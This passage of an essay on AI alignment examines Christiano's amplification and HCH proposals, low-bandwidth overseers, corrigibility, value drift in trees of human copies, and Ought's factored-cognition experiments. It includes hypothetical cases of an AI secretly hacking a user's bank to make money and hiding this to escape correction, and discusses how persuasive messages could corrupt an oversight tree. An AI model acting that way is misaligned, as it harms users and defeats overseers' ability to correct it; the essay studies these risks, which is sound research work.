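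At twenty words, the sentence is far too long for a low-bandwidth overseer to read. The overseer gets a pointer to it and a question about what it means, and Christiano's method goes like this:

1. Go through every way of cutting the sentence into two parts. With twenty words there are nineteen. One of them puts the children in the first part and the sitting still in the second.
2. Ask for the most plausible meanings of the first part, and how plausible each is. One answer is that it is a noun phrase which refers to {y} and whose use implies {x}.
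3. Ask the same about the second part. One answer is that it is a verb phrase whose use implies {z}, and that whatever noun it goes with satisfies {w}.
4. Pair each meaning of the first part with each meaning of the second, and ask what each pair could mean together. The most plausible result here is that {x} and {z} hold and that the thing {y} refers to satisfies {w}.
5. Ask how plausible that meaning is compared with the others. This leads to further questions about what would follow if it were true, how else the speaker could have put it, and how likely anyone is to want to express it. Deeper trees might also search large databases to see how common certain constructions are.

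This produces the obvious reading, on which some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still and others perhaps could. On the second reading, the undisciplined children in general tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano said the tree would have to go a lot deeper to find the second reading. He wasn't sure it could do so without either a very large database search that happened to turn up the idiom, or an explicit search through nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused with this one. He also said he might have missed a grammatical reading, because he hadn't done the whole tree, which would be exponentially slow.

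There are about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting a twenty-word sentence in two until only single words are left. The copies could avoid most of this work by sharing answers, since the sentence contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words. The questions about plausibility are probably harder to limit, because each can depend on almost anything a person knows about children, classrooms and why people complain.

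Although each piece of the tree has a very strict limit, Christiano says the tree's total running time should generally be exorbitant, since distillation means that nobody ever has to run the whole tree. He does require that learning all the sub-tasks not be much harder than learning the original task. Dai thought translation might fail this test. Software had learned to translate from pairs of matching sentences, but as far as he knew, none had learned to apply linguistics well enough to match that skill. Christiano agreed that the restriction applies to amplification in general. Ethics may well have the same problem, because a model could probably learn to predict people's verdicts on cases long before it could learn every step of the moral reasoning behind them.

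It is also hard to use the tree's mistakes to improve it. Suppose a customer sends back a translation that used the wrong one of two possible meanings. Ordinary training of a neural network adjusts all the connections that contributed to an error. But in the tree, a large group of sub-questions assessed each meaning, and it is hard to tell which answer caused the error. A programmer debugging translation software would check whether the intermediate results make sense, but that takes a feel for the language, which the overseers can't use.

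Saunders suggested working backwards from the corrected answer, asking at each step how a different sub-answer would have improved the result. In his example, the system breaks a vase because its database didn't mention that vases break. It adds the fact, and the next time an overseer looks up vases, the system takes more care. Christiano expected to take the simpler approach of storing the experience and trusting the part of the system that makes decisions from stored experience. Either method might work for vases and translations, because a broken vase or an annoyed customer shows that something went wrong, but a wrong answer about Z will produce no comparable evidence.

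### From translation to moral judgement

Dai's real concern was what happens when an overseer divides up a user's request. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* he says this requires understanding what the user means, competence at the job, and corrigibility, and he suspects that people rely on tacit knowledge for all three. When he tries to be corrigible himself, he seems to build a picture of the user from everything he knows about that person and about people generally, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that balances the request as given against the user's morals and values and, above all, keeps the user in control, but he could not write down how he does the balancing.

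He thinks an overseer who learned all this in small pieces would be too literal and would not notice. A person with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has two meanings. Similarly, a person with a shallow grasp of a user's values may see no need to ask about an instruction that any friend of the user would question.

He gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make money. The AI hacks into the user's bank without leaving a trace, because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable system would probably avoid. For him, it would be a failure of corrigibility only if the AI had hidden the hack to escape correction. Saunders, who was also defending the scheme, disagreed. He counted it as a failure of corrigibility because the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then optimised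 that model too hard.

Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "corrigibility". Dai later added a note to his post saying that he and Christiano used the word differently. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano agreed that if there is a useful concept here, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet". The lack of a definition matters more for low-bandwidth overseers than for ordinary employees. An employee can be helpful without a definition of helpfulness, but someone has to decide in advance how an overseer who sees only seven words should behave.

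The way an overseer divides a question can also do harm by itself. An overseer working out what the user would want the system to do might first ask what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. Saunders explains that this division is not corrigible. The first answer will be an approximation, and a copy given the second question has to pick whatever action scores best on it, even if the user would object. Christiano recommends instead asking what the system should do given that {V} is its best guess about the user's values. An overseer who receives that question knows that {V} is a guess about a particular person, and may decide to check with them first.

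The two questions differ by a few words, and even people who had studied the scheme had trouble seeing the difference. Dai and Saunders both misunderstood Christiano's original paragraph about it, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too. Christiano said he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible either.

He did sketch how a tree of messages might represent what a user values. For example, a message could be that in situations like {x} the user mostly cares about {y}, but that this might change if the system could affect {z}. Here {x}, {y} and {z} are pointers, and each leads to a large tree of its own. The tree under {z} might cover effects on the amount of morally relevant experience, and everything that could change the user's mind about what counts as such experience.

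This gives Christiano a partial answer to Armstrong's case of the last male passenger pigeon. The driver's instructions could say that arriving on time matters most unless {the action would destroy something irreplaceable}. No copy has to read the full list of exceptions, because each copy opens that part of the tree only when it seems relevant. But a copy that reads only "bird in road" has no reason to open it, and someone must already have thought to include irreplaceable things.

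Dai asked whether anyone would need a proper theory of value before trusting such messages. Christiano expected the system to improvise, as people do, and to become more formal over time. Dai replied that people improvise with advantages the system would lack. They have a partly inherited sense of human values, and they revise it by a process that changes their brains in ways nobody understands. He saw a risk that the system's improvised method would be worse than this from the start, and a separate risk that the system would be worse than people at improving it. Christiano objected that one could say the same about thousands of human abilities, including negotiating treaties and making laws. Dai thought values and philosophy were special because the system would need them to develop substitutes for many of the other abilities. A system that can reason well about what is worth wanting can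 probably work out how to write laws, but skill at writing laws would help it less in deciding what to want.

### More context or more safety

Saunders compares the two designs in some detail, and the main differences are these:

| | High-bandwidth overseer | Low-bandwidth overseer |
|---|---|---|
| What one person sees | As much as they can read in the time allowed | One short message from a fixed list |
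| Tacit knowledge | Available when they see enough of the task | Mostly lost |
| Main danger | One corrupted copy corrupts others | The system misunderstands or can't do the task |
| What people must work out first | How to divide tasks into pieces of a reasonable size | How to divide tasks into tiny pieces, what corrigibility is, and how to do philosophy explicitly |

In the thread under Dai's post, Saunders connected this trade-off to two meanings of corrigibility. A system is corrigible in the first sense if it never deliberately aims at a bad outcome for the user, and in the second if its actions leave the user in control, which also takes skill. Suppose a user doesn't mind a bank robbery but doesn't want to go to prison. An AI that plans the robbery, underestimates the police and gets the user arrested has failed only in the second sense.

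Saunders thinks amplification has to guarantee the first kind even in the worst case. He thinks no system with limited knowledge can guarantee the second kind in the same way, and expects only good average performance. Short messages help with the guarantee because people can check how an overseer handles a finite list of them, but they also tell the overseer little about the situation, which makes good performance harder.

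The last entry in the table matters most for philosophy. Saunders says that a high-bandwidth overseer could read a summary of a difficult decision and use good judgement without an explicit theory of how to decide. With low-bandwidth overseers, people would first have to understand metaphilosophy well enough to turn it into a procedure for lookup tables. This is one of Dai's five routes to a good future, in which people work out what philosophical reasoning is and program it in. So the safer design requires someone to solve much of the philosophical problem before the system starts.

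Saunders does offer some hope by suggesting that metaphilosophy might be easier than philosophy. Someone who doesn't know the right theory of decision-making might still be able to define a procedure that would eventually find it. Similarly, mathematicians often describe searches that are certain to find an answer but would take too long to run. But they can say what counts as an answer, and it isn't obvious that anyone can do this for ethics.

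He also thinks people could use the high-bandwidth design for a few specific tasks, briefly and with only a few rounds of amplification, while they prepare something that scales better. That would be bounded task delegation in the ordinary sense. For example, the system might help prevent a disaster while people kept questions like the one about Z for themselves.

### Preparing the overseer

Saunders made the most practical suggestion for keeping messages short without losing too much, which was to prepare the overseers beforehand. The limits apply only while the system is running, so the preparation can take as long as people like. In the thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he proposed training overseers in AI safety and testing them with queries designed to cause mistakes. He also wanted an "overseer's manual", a checklist for behaving corrigibly that would draw on extensive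 earlier thought about how small queries can mislead. The preparation should be safe because people would do it in normal circumstances, where they can read whole books and talk to each other.

This plan requires a community of researchers with plenty of time to train someone who can find an ambiguity with the help of many assistants, so nobody has to spot it alone in fifteen minutes. Saunders agreed that this seemed hard and might fail, and wanted to see experiments like those at Ought, a research group testing divided reasoning.

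Dai replied that the manual would have to contain a full method for modelling a user and detecting mistakes in the model, written out in steps small enough for someone who sees only a few words. The overseers can't use their natural ability to understand people, and they can't describe that ability either. He said they would then be "human transistors", performing mechanical steps in a computation that somebody else had designed. If researchers knew the method that well, they could program a computer to follow it.

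Saunders answered that instructions in ordinary language are much easier to write than a formal program, though harder to verify. He imagined asking an overseer what a word could mean and then sending out one question for each meaning. A program could do the same with a dictionary, but compiling one takes far more work than preparing a person. Dai was unimpressed by this example because dictionaries already exist and are not very expensive to make.

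Christiano gave two other advantages. A person who sees only small inputs can still do much more than a hand-written program. More importantly, researchers might be able to write a program that works but is hopelessly slow, and repeated amplification and distillation could produce a fast approximation of it. Dai pointed out that this second case doesn't need a human overseer. Christiano agreed and put the probability of this scenario at about 50%, assuming his approach works at all.

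That is a large concession on whether amplification can do ethics. The scheme was originally attractive because the system would copy how a sensible person thinks, including whatever that person could not explain. Saunders concludes that with low-bandwidth overseers, people have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that explicit reasoning. In the population example, this means someone has to write down how to choose between giving up Addition and accepting Z before any overseer starts work.

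### Learning the missing skills again

Christiano's other answer is that the system can recover what it loses. It could study texts and recordings, question people outside the system, and store what it learned for later use. For translation, it might learn how to use human translators safely. Relying on outside information carries risks too, but he thinks this at least separates the problem from training the system.

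Dai raised two objections in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. First, the overseers at the start contribute little except the ability to carry out literal instructions, so he couldn't see why this would be better than ordinary machine learning on the same material. Second, the original trade-off returns when the system consults people. Long inputs may corrupt them, so that the system learns from corrupted answers, but short inputs won't give it the knowledge it is looking for.

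The second objection is weaker for what people have already written, including a great deal of moral philosophy, since a system can't corrupt the author of a book by reading it. But somebody in the tree still has to decide which books to believe, and books are long inputs that might contain the misleading arguments the message limit is meant to keep out.

So Christiano needs a starting point that is simple enough to be safe but can still improve. He hopes to find a small core of reasoning that doesn't start working against the user as amplification proceeds, and that gets better at understanding the user, noticing ambiguities and deciding when to ask. He doesn't expect the core to be good at any of these at first, and he agrees that it can't reliably detect ambiguities. Dai remarked that such early systems must think in a very alien way, because they would lack common sense, a natural grasp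 of language and human values. He wished Christiano had told readers in big letters to throw out their old intuitions.

Dai also worried about the period before the core has improved, when a system that models its user worse than a typical person does must either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano thought such a system would not necessarily be more dangerous overall, since understanding the user is only one of many factors that affect an assistant's danger. He was also unsure whether it would still be worse at modelling people by the time it reached human level. He thought this would depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and what the model used it for. Both were guessing, because nobody had built such a core. Christiano called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection, and admitted a significant risk that he would become very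 pessimistic about the pure version of his approach.

### Yudkowsky's challenge and what Christiano gives up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He wrote that the plan seemed to have many free variables. When he raised an objection, Christiano would give an answer that dealt with part of it but, in Yudkowsky's view, made another difficulty worse. Yudkowsky could not see any concrete setup that fixed all the variables at once and made the whole scheme work.

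This complaint applies well to message length. A defender can answer worries about competence by imagining an overseer with a day to read, and worries about corruption by imagining one who sees two words. Both answers may be good, but they describe different systems. Christiano had said openly, though, that the low-bandwidth version gives up some abilities, and he and Dai spent much of their exchange trying to find out how many.

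Yudkowsky had used calculus as an example of something that many short-lived workers might be unable to understand between them. Christiano replied that people can always distribute knowledge they have formalised, because the formal steps divide easily, and that intuition only reaches the same conclusions faster. This seems right for calculus, where a student with no feel for the subject can still check each line of a derivation. It doesn't help with ethics unless someone can formalise ethics too, and the computer model of reflective equilibrium shows how much such a formalisation can leave out.

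Christiano accepts Dai's argument for abilities that are truly indivisible. If a skill exists only in the connections of someone's brain and works only on whole inputs, amplification has to rebuild it from scratch. If the skill came from experience of the world, the system has to learn it from the world again. Christiano is willing to tolerate this because he wants a system that learns well from whatever information it receives, and he doesn't need it to keep what H already happens to know. For him the important question is whether a person who had never learned the skill could still be "universal", meaning that enough copies of that person, working together for long enough, could reach any level of sophistication.

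For translation this trade-off is probably worthwhile, because the languages exist independently of H and millions of other speakers can correct the system. Some moral knowledge is similar. Whether a particular user would mind a bank robbery is a fact about that user, and a system that has lost H's feel for people can still ask. But when H chooses between giving up Addition and accepting Z, there may be no separate fact to look up, because the scheme uses H's considered judgement as the standard for a good answer. If the system drops that judgement and learns a replacement from books and interviews, the writers and interviewees will have settled the question instead of H.

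## A tree of humans as a stand-in for long reflection

H's considered judgement can be the standard for a good answer only if someone can define it. A natural definition is whatever H would conclude after thinking for long enough in good conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of definition indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the approach as specifying an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions. Christiano has worked out two versions. In the older one, a simulated person deliberates almost without limit. In HCH, each person thinks only briefly, but there can be any number of people.

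Either version might well be able to do philosophy, so the first half of Dai's dilemma is less of a threat here. The second half is a greater threat, because the people involved might end up with values that H would reject.

### One person with almost unlimited time

*Indirect decision theory* contains a simple definition of this kind. For any possible world w,

U(w) = how good the person would judge w to be after ideal reflection

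A powerful AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U. The person can define U without knowing whether Z is better than A, because U refers to whatever they would eventually decide.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition precise. In outline, the definition starts with a mathematical description of one human mind and places that person in a simulated environment with a very powerful computer. The person can think, study and build tools for as long as they like. Then they output a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. The definition is effectively a program that would print this number if run for an extremely long time.

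The hope is that a capable AI can predict roughly what the program would print without anyone running it, just as people can often predict what a friend would say after thinking for a long time. For example, an AI might be confident that the simulated person would not want everyone dead long before it had any idea what they would say about Z.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and the consequences would not obviously be terrible.

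Christiano gave the simulated person no deadline because he wanted the deliberation to continue until it had probably settled. This is the purest form of open-ended value delegation, and it could go wrong in several ways. The person might not be clever enough to make good use of even a million years. Years in an artificial world might also change them in unforeseeable ways. If they add other people to the simulation for company, they may all pressure each other to conform.

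The AI could also be a problem, because it benefits if the number is easy to make large. The program can take no outside input, which stops the AI from contacting the simulated person directly. But if that person has a huge computer, they may decide to study or simulate the same AI, and its behaviour in the simulation could influence what they output.

These risks also make it odd to define a person's values as the deliberation's output, because anyone who can describe how the deliberation might corrupt somebody is already judging it by some other standard.

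### The definition of HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted on his blog in 2016), Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, which gives a tree of Hughs, each able to consult further copies.

Let h(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult a machine M. Then HCH is a machine that satisfies

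M(Q) = h(Q, M) for every question Q

Rafael Harth, a commenter on the essay, points out that HCH is a family of schemes, because someone has to choose the human and how long each copy gets to think. Time also has to stop for each copy while it waits for replies.

In the basic version, sometimes called weak HCH, a copy receives one question and returns one answer. In strong HCH, copies can have longer exchanges, and their messages can contain pointers to other copies, whom the recipient can question directly. Some descriptions also include a shared memory that all the copies can read and edit. With enough copies, strong HCH can compute anything a Turing machine can.

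Strong HCH would help with the population question, because a copy working on Addition could follow a pointer to the copy that judged Z and ask why it found Z so bad. But strong HCH also weakens one of the limits. Each copy still has a fixed time to think, but the scope of what it can look into is no longer fixed.

Christiano called HCH the best way he had found to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems. In another version of the essay, published on Arbital as *Humans consulting HCH*, he called it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

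HCH is much more concrete than U(w), but someone has to argue that its answers match what a person would think after reflecting. U(w) doesn't need this argument because U refers by definition to the person's judgement after ideal reflection, even if nobody can say what ideal reflection is.

### When the definition has more than one solution

A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* suspected that the equation that defines HCH has many solutions. One might be a machine that gives the same "universal answer" to every question, and reading that answer brainwashes Hugh into repeating it. This machine would satisfy the definition because it would correctly imitate a brainwashed Hugh. In another solution, every copy of Hugh might believe that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof.

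Christiano agreed that the definition can have more than one solution if the chains of questions never end. If one of the solutions is bad, he said, someone has to rule it out rather than assume that a method will happen to find the right one.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the chain ends. If Hugh passes a question to the machine unchanged, so does every copy of Hugh, and nobody does any work. A reader, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh answer any question he can and divide any question he can't. Hugh could attach a record of how the question arose, so that a copy would notice a loop in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. He could also reply that he didn't know how to make progress. Kennaway concluded that each new question has to be "smaller" than the one before in some strict sense. In that case there is only one solution, because the smallest questions need no help and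 each larger one depends only on smaller ones.

Mathematicians can often reduce a theorem to lemmas and those lemmas to simpler ones. Moral questions are harder to break down this way because, in reflective equilibrium, a person judges principles by their consequences and the consequences by the principles, so neither is a smaller question to which the other can be reduced.

In the population question, for example, suppose the copies take Equalising and Transitivity for granted. A copy asked about Addition accepts it only if the machine answers that Z is better than A. A copy asked whether Z is better than A says yes only if the machine's answer on Addition is yes. This has two solutions, one in which both answers are yes and one in which both are no.

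A limit on depth would force a single answer. Each question could carry a counter that goes down by one with each new question, and the copy that receives a zero would have to give its immediate reaction. Most people's immediate reaction is to accept Addition and to deny that Z is better. If Hugh asks about Addition with the counter at 6, the questions alternate until a copy considers Addition at zero and says yes. Every copy above it then says yes too, so Hugh hears that Addition is true. If he starts at 5, the last copy considers Z and says no, so Hugh hears that Addition is false. His answer depends on whether the counter starts at an even or an odd number.

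Real people would weigh the replies against their own reactions instead of repeating them, so the effect would be weaker. But the limit that makes the definition precise can still affect the verdict.

### How large the tree is

Consider a tree in which each copy has fifteen minutes and sends out ten sub-questions, with six levels below the person at the top. The total number of calls is

1 + 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ + 10⁶ = 1,111,111

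At fifteen minutes each, the copies think for a total of about 278,000 hours, or 32 years without a break. If each copy sends out its ten questions together and the copies on each level work in parallel, the whole tree finishes in 1 hour and 45 minutes.

Here too, the whole is unbounded even though each piece is bounded, because the definition of HCH allows any number of levels. Each extra level makes the tree about ten times larger, and a tree with nine levels below the top contains about 32,000 years of thought. A real system would have to stop at some level, but no one has a theory of how many levels are needed for a moral question.

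In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, someone asked Christiano to name the hardest problem he could imagine being solved by a ten-level tree in which each person had one day and ten queries. He guessed that the tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers, but said that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years. The commenter replied that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at different levels. Christiano did not answer in that thread.

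Some of the optimism comes from the argument that enough time can make up for lesser ability. Suppose a brilliant person who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and someone a little less able could make the same progress a hundred times more slowly. If three such steps lead down to a person of fairly ordinary ability, that person would need 2,000 × 100³ = 2 billion years. A tree with fourteen levels below the top, in which each copy works for fifteen minutes and can ask ten questions, would provide more than that much time.

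The factor of a hundred is a guess, but the argument has some force for mathematics, because the person can check a proof at the end even if the two billion years have changed them. In ethics, they would have to check the answer using values that may have changed over that time.

### Whether a tree can replace one long thinker

Supporters of amplification often describe HCH as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. A favourite example is buying a house. Someone willing to live in any of several hundred cities could spend years comparing every neighbourhood for safety, price, things to do and walkability. With many copies of themselves, they could assign a separate copy to check each feature of each neighbourhood. Other copies would use these reports to judge each neighbourhood, and the rest would compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

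This works well if the person knows what they want from a house, but people often discover this by looking. After forty viewings, a buyer may realise that they care much more about quiet than about price, and they will judge the next house differently. In the tree, the copy that visits the noisy street is there to report on safety, and a different copy compares prices without having heard the traffic.

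Critics say that HCH resembles an enormous bureaucracy more than a person thinking for a long time, because nobody in it thinks for long. Several supporters agreed that the comparison with such a person is not literally true. They use it to make a different claim more intuitive, that a large team of copies of a non-expert can be as capable as an expert. For example, a business owner who knows no law might need a year of study to write a good contract, but perhaps an immense number of copies of that owner could write one equally well.

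That is enough for contracts, where the aim is to match an existing expert's skill, but not for the question about Z. There, H wanted to know what H would come to believe after long reflection, and an equally capable team might come to believe something else.

The copies could imitate a long thinker more closely by working as a relay. Each would think for fifteen minutes, write notes, and hand them to the next copy. A relay with as many copies as the six-level tree would need more than a million sets of notes. Notes can hold arguments and results, but they leave out most of what Dai calls the reasoner's hidden state. One defender of HCH conceded that long reflection may be among the tasks HCH is least suited to, since it seems to require the people doing it to change significantly. Giving each copy months instead of minutes would help, but each copy's thinking would then be much less limited.

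Christiano thinks people can view the tree as a person thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will. He also finds it unclear what "a human thinking for 10,000 years" would mean, and treats HCH as one way to define the phrase. A real person who lived that long might not keep their values either. This is a fair reply to anyone who would trust that person but not the tree, though it leaves both open to value drift.

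### How values could change inside a tree

A single reflective person can drift by being persuaded of one thing after another. A tree of humans can drift in the same way and also carries other risks, even if every copy in it means well.

Suppose a copy near the bottom of the tree ignores its task and replies with a gripping argument that it says the person at the top urgently needs to hear. Its reader may find this more important than the answer they asked for and pass it on. When many arguments are passed up this way, the ones that reach the top are those that people most want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

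In the tree with six levels below the top, a million copies work on the lowest level. If one in 10,000 of them writes something gripping and false, there are 100 such messages. Each has to get past five intermediate copies to reach the top. If each of these copies independently passes it on with probability 0.1, the expected number that arrive is 100 × 0.1⁵ = 0.001. If the probability is 0.5, the expected number is 100 × 0.5⁵, or about three.

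But the five readers are copies of the same person, so they are unlikely to react independently. Suppose half of the 100 messages contain the sort of argument that always convinces H. Those 50 messages convince every reader on the way up and reach the top. If the readers were different people, they might have stopped some of them.

One way to approximate HCH could make this worse. Christiano defines max-HCH as the output of a learning algorithm that tries to get the highest rating from a human who can consult max-HCH. He thinks max-HCH could probably be as capable as its underlying algorithm, while a variant that only predicts what the human would say probably could not. But an algorithm that searches for highly rated answers will find persuasive ones more often than it would by chance.

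Each time someone divides a question, it loses some context and changes a little. Hugh might ask which world he would prefer after considering everything he cares about. Several levels down, a copy is asked which world contains more welfare, because that was one of the things to consider. If the copy answers "Z is better", Hugh may mistake a claim about total welfare for an answer to his whole question. He will then have adopted total welfare as his standard without anyone arguing for it.

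If each of six rewordings keeps an important qualification with probability 0.9, the qualification reaches the bottom of the tree with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. In strong HCH, copies can recover what was lost by following pointers back to the original question and asking what it meant. This takes time, and a copy will only do it if it suspects that something is missing.

**Shared errors.** The obvious protection against mistakes is to ask several copies and take the majority answer. If each of three copies is wrong with probability 0.1 and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

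3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If a copy needs ten correct sub-answers, asking every question three times lowers the chance that at least one is wrong from 65% to 25%. But each copy then makes thirty calls instead of ten, so the six-level tree grows from 1.1 million calls to about 754 million.

If the error comes from something the copies share, all three are right or wrong together, so the majority is still wrong with probability 0.1. If a shared mistake instead accounts for 0.05 of that 0.1 and the rest is independent, the majority of three is wrong with probability about 0.058, and adding more copies cannot bring this below 0.05.

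Moral errors are probably often shared across copies. If Huemer is right that nobody can really imagine large numbers, then every copy of H will find Z worse than it is. Their agreement could even do harm, because a copy that reads a unanimous report has less reason to question its own reaction.

H could be a small team instead of one person, with members chosen because they disagree, and different levels of the tree could use different teams. This should reduce the errors that come from one person's upbringing or temperament, but it wouldn't remove the errors that most people make. The members would also have different values, so someone would have to decide whose values count when they disagree.

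### Whether copies avoid the problems of organisations

Some researchers expect HCH to fail for the same reasons as large organisations. There, people hide awkward evidence and blame each other's departments, and good arguments get lost between levels. Dai is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he doubts that this comparison proves much. Standard economic explanations of such failures assume that people have different interests, but copies of H would not be competing for promotion. Organisations also have to limit how many people they employ, whereas an imagined tree can add copies of H without paying them.

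The critics answer that shared goals are not enough. Companies of about twenty people, most of whom want the company to succeed, still have trouble coordinating. Working out whose contribution led to a success or a failure is hard even when nobody is trying to cheat. People also reflexively hide evidence against their own answers, and a copy that does so will sound more convincing to the copy above it.

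A supporter suggested that 90% or even 99% of the copies could work on supervising the others and improving how they reason. No human organisation could assign that share of its staff to this work, but a tree might be able to. However, the same copies would have to design the supervision, a task critics consider about as hard as aligning an AI.

Experiments would help more because they would often expose a persuasive falsehood early, but copies comparing A with Z can't run experiments and can only consult more copies.

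### Corrigibility as a defence against drift

Christiano's main answer to gradual drift is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls a system corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people find and correct mistakes in the AI they built, stay informed about what it does, clarify their preferences, and keep control of their resources. Such a system also tries to make sure that later systems do the same.

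Christiano contrasts this with an agent that has values of its own. If those values are a slightly distorted version of its user's, the agent will want to build successors with the same distortion, and further mistakes may accumulate. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the user's values, even where it has misunderstood them. It needs only a rough picture of the user to know that the user would prefer it to have a more accurate one. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead towards the same acceptable result, which he calls a broad basin of attraction. He compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of balancing on a beam.

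As a team grows through amplification, its values may drift, but the team will keep trying to correct the drift as long as it is too small to destroy the team's corrigibility.

Some simple arithmetic shows what this requires. Let d[n] be the distance between the team's values and the user's after n rounds. Each round adds a new error e and removes a fraction c of the existing distance:

d[n+1] = (1 − c) × d[n] + e

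Suppose e is 1, d starts at 0, and the team stops being corrigible when d reaches 10. With no correction, this happens in round 10. If the team removes a fifth of the distance in each round, d never rises above e/c = 5, and the team stays corrigible indefinitely. If it removes only a twentieth, d heads towards 20 and passes 10 in round 14. So a team must notice enough of its drift in each round, as well as want to correct it.

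It also matters why an agent is corrigible. Christiano warns that if an agent cooperates only because it believes this serves long-term values it shares with its user, a slight difference in those values could make the two opponents. He prefers agents that follow the user's short-term preferences, which include being told the truth and having a working off switch. He thinks a system can predict these preferences without a detailed model of the user, and that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a deceptive plan.

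He calls the essay "rambling" and its argument "not at all formal". He accepts that some small changes would still push a system out of the basin, and that a system that learns corrigibility may fail in situations unlike its training. He gives even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

For ordinary tasks, it seems reasonable to rely partly on this argument, because a user who dislikes the result can say so and a corrigible system will listen. Philosophical deliberation is a harder case because its purpose is to change somebody's mind. Suppose Huemer's argument about large numbers travels up the tree and persuades Hugh that Z is better than A. A copy that wants to protect Hugh from manipulation has to evaluate the argument, because Hugh has learned something if it is good and been misled if it is bad.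 Asking whether Hugh would object doesn't help much, since he would have objected beforehand and would approve afterwards.

The correction also needs a standard to correct towards. When H uses the tree as an assistant, H is outside it and can object to its answers. But if the tree defines H's considered judgement, no one outside it has the authority to say that it has drifted. H could treat the present H as the authority, but then no amount of reflection could show that the present H was wrong.

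### Limits on what people pass on

Supporters can also limit what the copies send to each other with milder rules than a cap of a few words. Copies could report probabilities without trying to persuade, mark any reply that goes beyond the question, and attach a pointer to the original wording so readers can check it. A copy could refuse to pass on an argument until another copy has looked for the best objection to it.

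Such rules would probably stop many of the gripping messages in the example above, but they would also slow down unexpected arguments that are correct. Christiano acknowledges that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to keep reflecting the human's interests. He leaves open whether a prudent person can have enough of both.

Christiano told Dai that amplification would not solve value drift over a long deliberation. He returned to the problem later when he revised his 2012 definition so that it no longer depended on a simulated person in a strange environment. In the revised version, people keep living in the real world under an AI's protection and gradually hand the question to their later selves. Christiano granted that these people might come to regret something about their early deliberation, but thought this was basically a problem for any approach.

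So value drift is a reason to be careful with any very long reflection, including one by ordinary people over centuries. Those people would at least have children, critics and rivals who could object along the way, and they could stop when the conclusions began to look strange. But the six-level tree fits 32 years of thought into less than two hours, and the person at the top sees only ten short answers.

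## Experiments that split reasoning among people and models with little context

Nobody can build HCH, but people can divide a question among themselves under similar limits. Ought, the research group whose experiments Saunders wanted to see, tried this until the end of 2019 and called it factored cognition. Ought (2018) proposed dividing the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that need almost no context, so that the people who supervise a piece don't have to know the larger question.

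One early test ran the relay with real people. Each person had a few minutes to work on a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs, and left notes for the next person in a shared document. According to one participant's account, which a critic of amplification later retold, people spent most of their turn trying to catch up and repeated each other's work. Eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

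A supporter of amplification had predicted much the same result. He guessed that if the problem took one person 45 minutes, the fifth participant might well solve it alone, and that a harder problem might never get solved unless an expert could do it in ten minutes. He would have been more hopeful if each person had had half an hour. The evidence is second-hand and comes from a few people who had little time to develop good note-taking habits. Still, they struggled to use half-finished notes even on a puzzle whose final answer a computer can confirm at once. Philosophical notes would probably be harder to continue from, and there would be no final answer to confirm.

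By October 2019, Ought had switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' finished work. More than 60 participants together worked over 150 hours a week. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the typical participant as a judge who answers a question about a text, such as what a music critic thinks of an album, without reading the text. The judge can read at most 650 characters and has to rely on experts who have read the whole text. Amplification would put people in the same position, since they would have to judge work by systems that know more than they do.

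### Film reviews, one step at a time

The most detailed results are in Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by Saunders and five colleagues. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.

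The expert next built the best case for the claim, whether it was true or false. A second expert looked for quotes from the review that undermined the case. The result is called a claim tree, and Ought prepared each one at three depths. At depth 0 it contains only the claim. At depth 1 it adds quotes for and against. At depth 2 the claim rests on sub-claims, and the quotes support or undermine those. In simplified form, one of the depth-2 trees looked like this:

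- Claim: the reviewer is glad that the film's political statement has spread around the world even though China banned the film.
  - Sub-claim 1: the reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about the interpretation of Chinese history.
  - Sub-claim 2: the reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
  - Sub-claim 3: the reviewer describes the politically charged reception of the film.
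  - Sub-claim 4: the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

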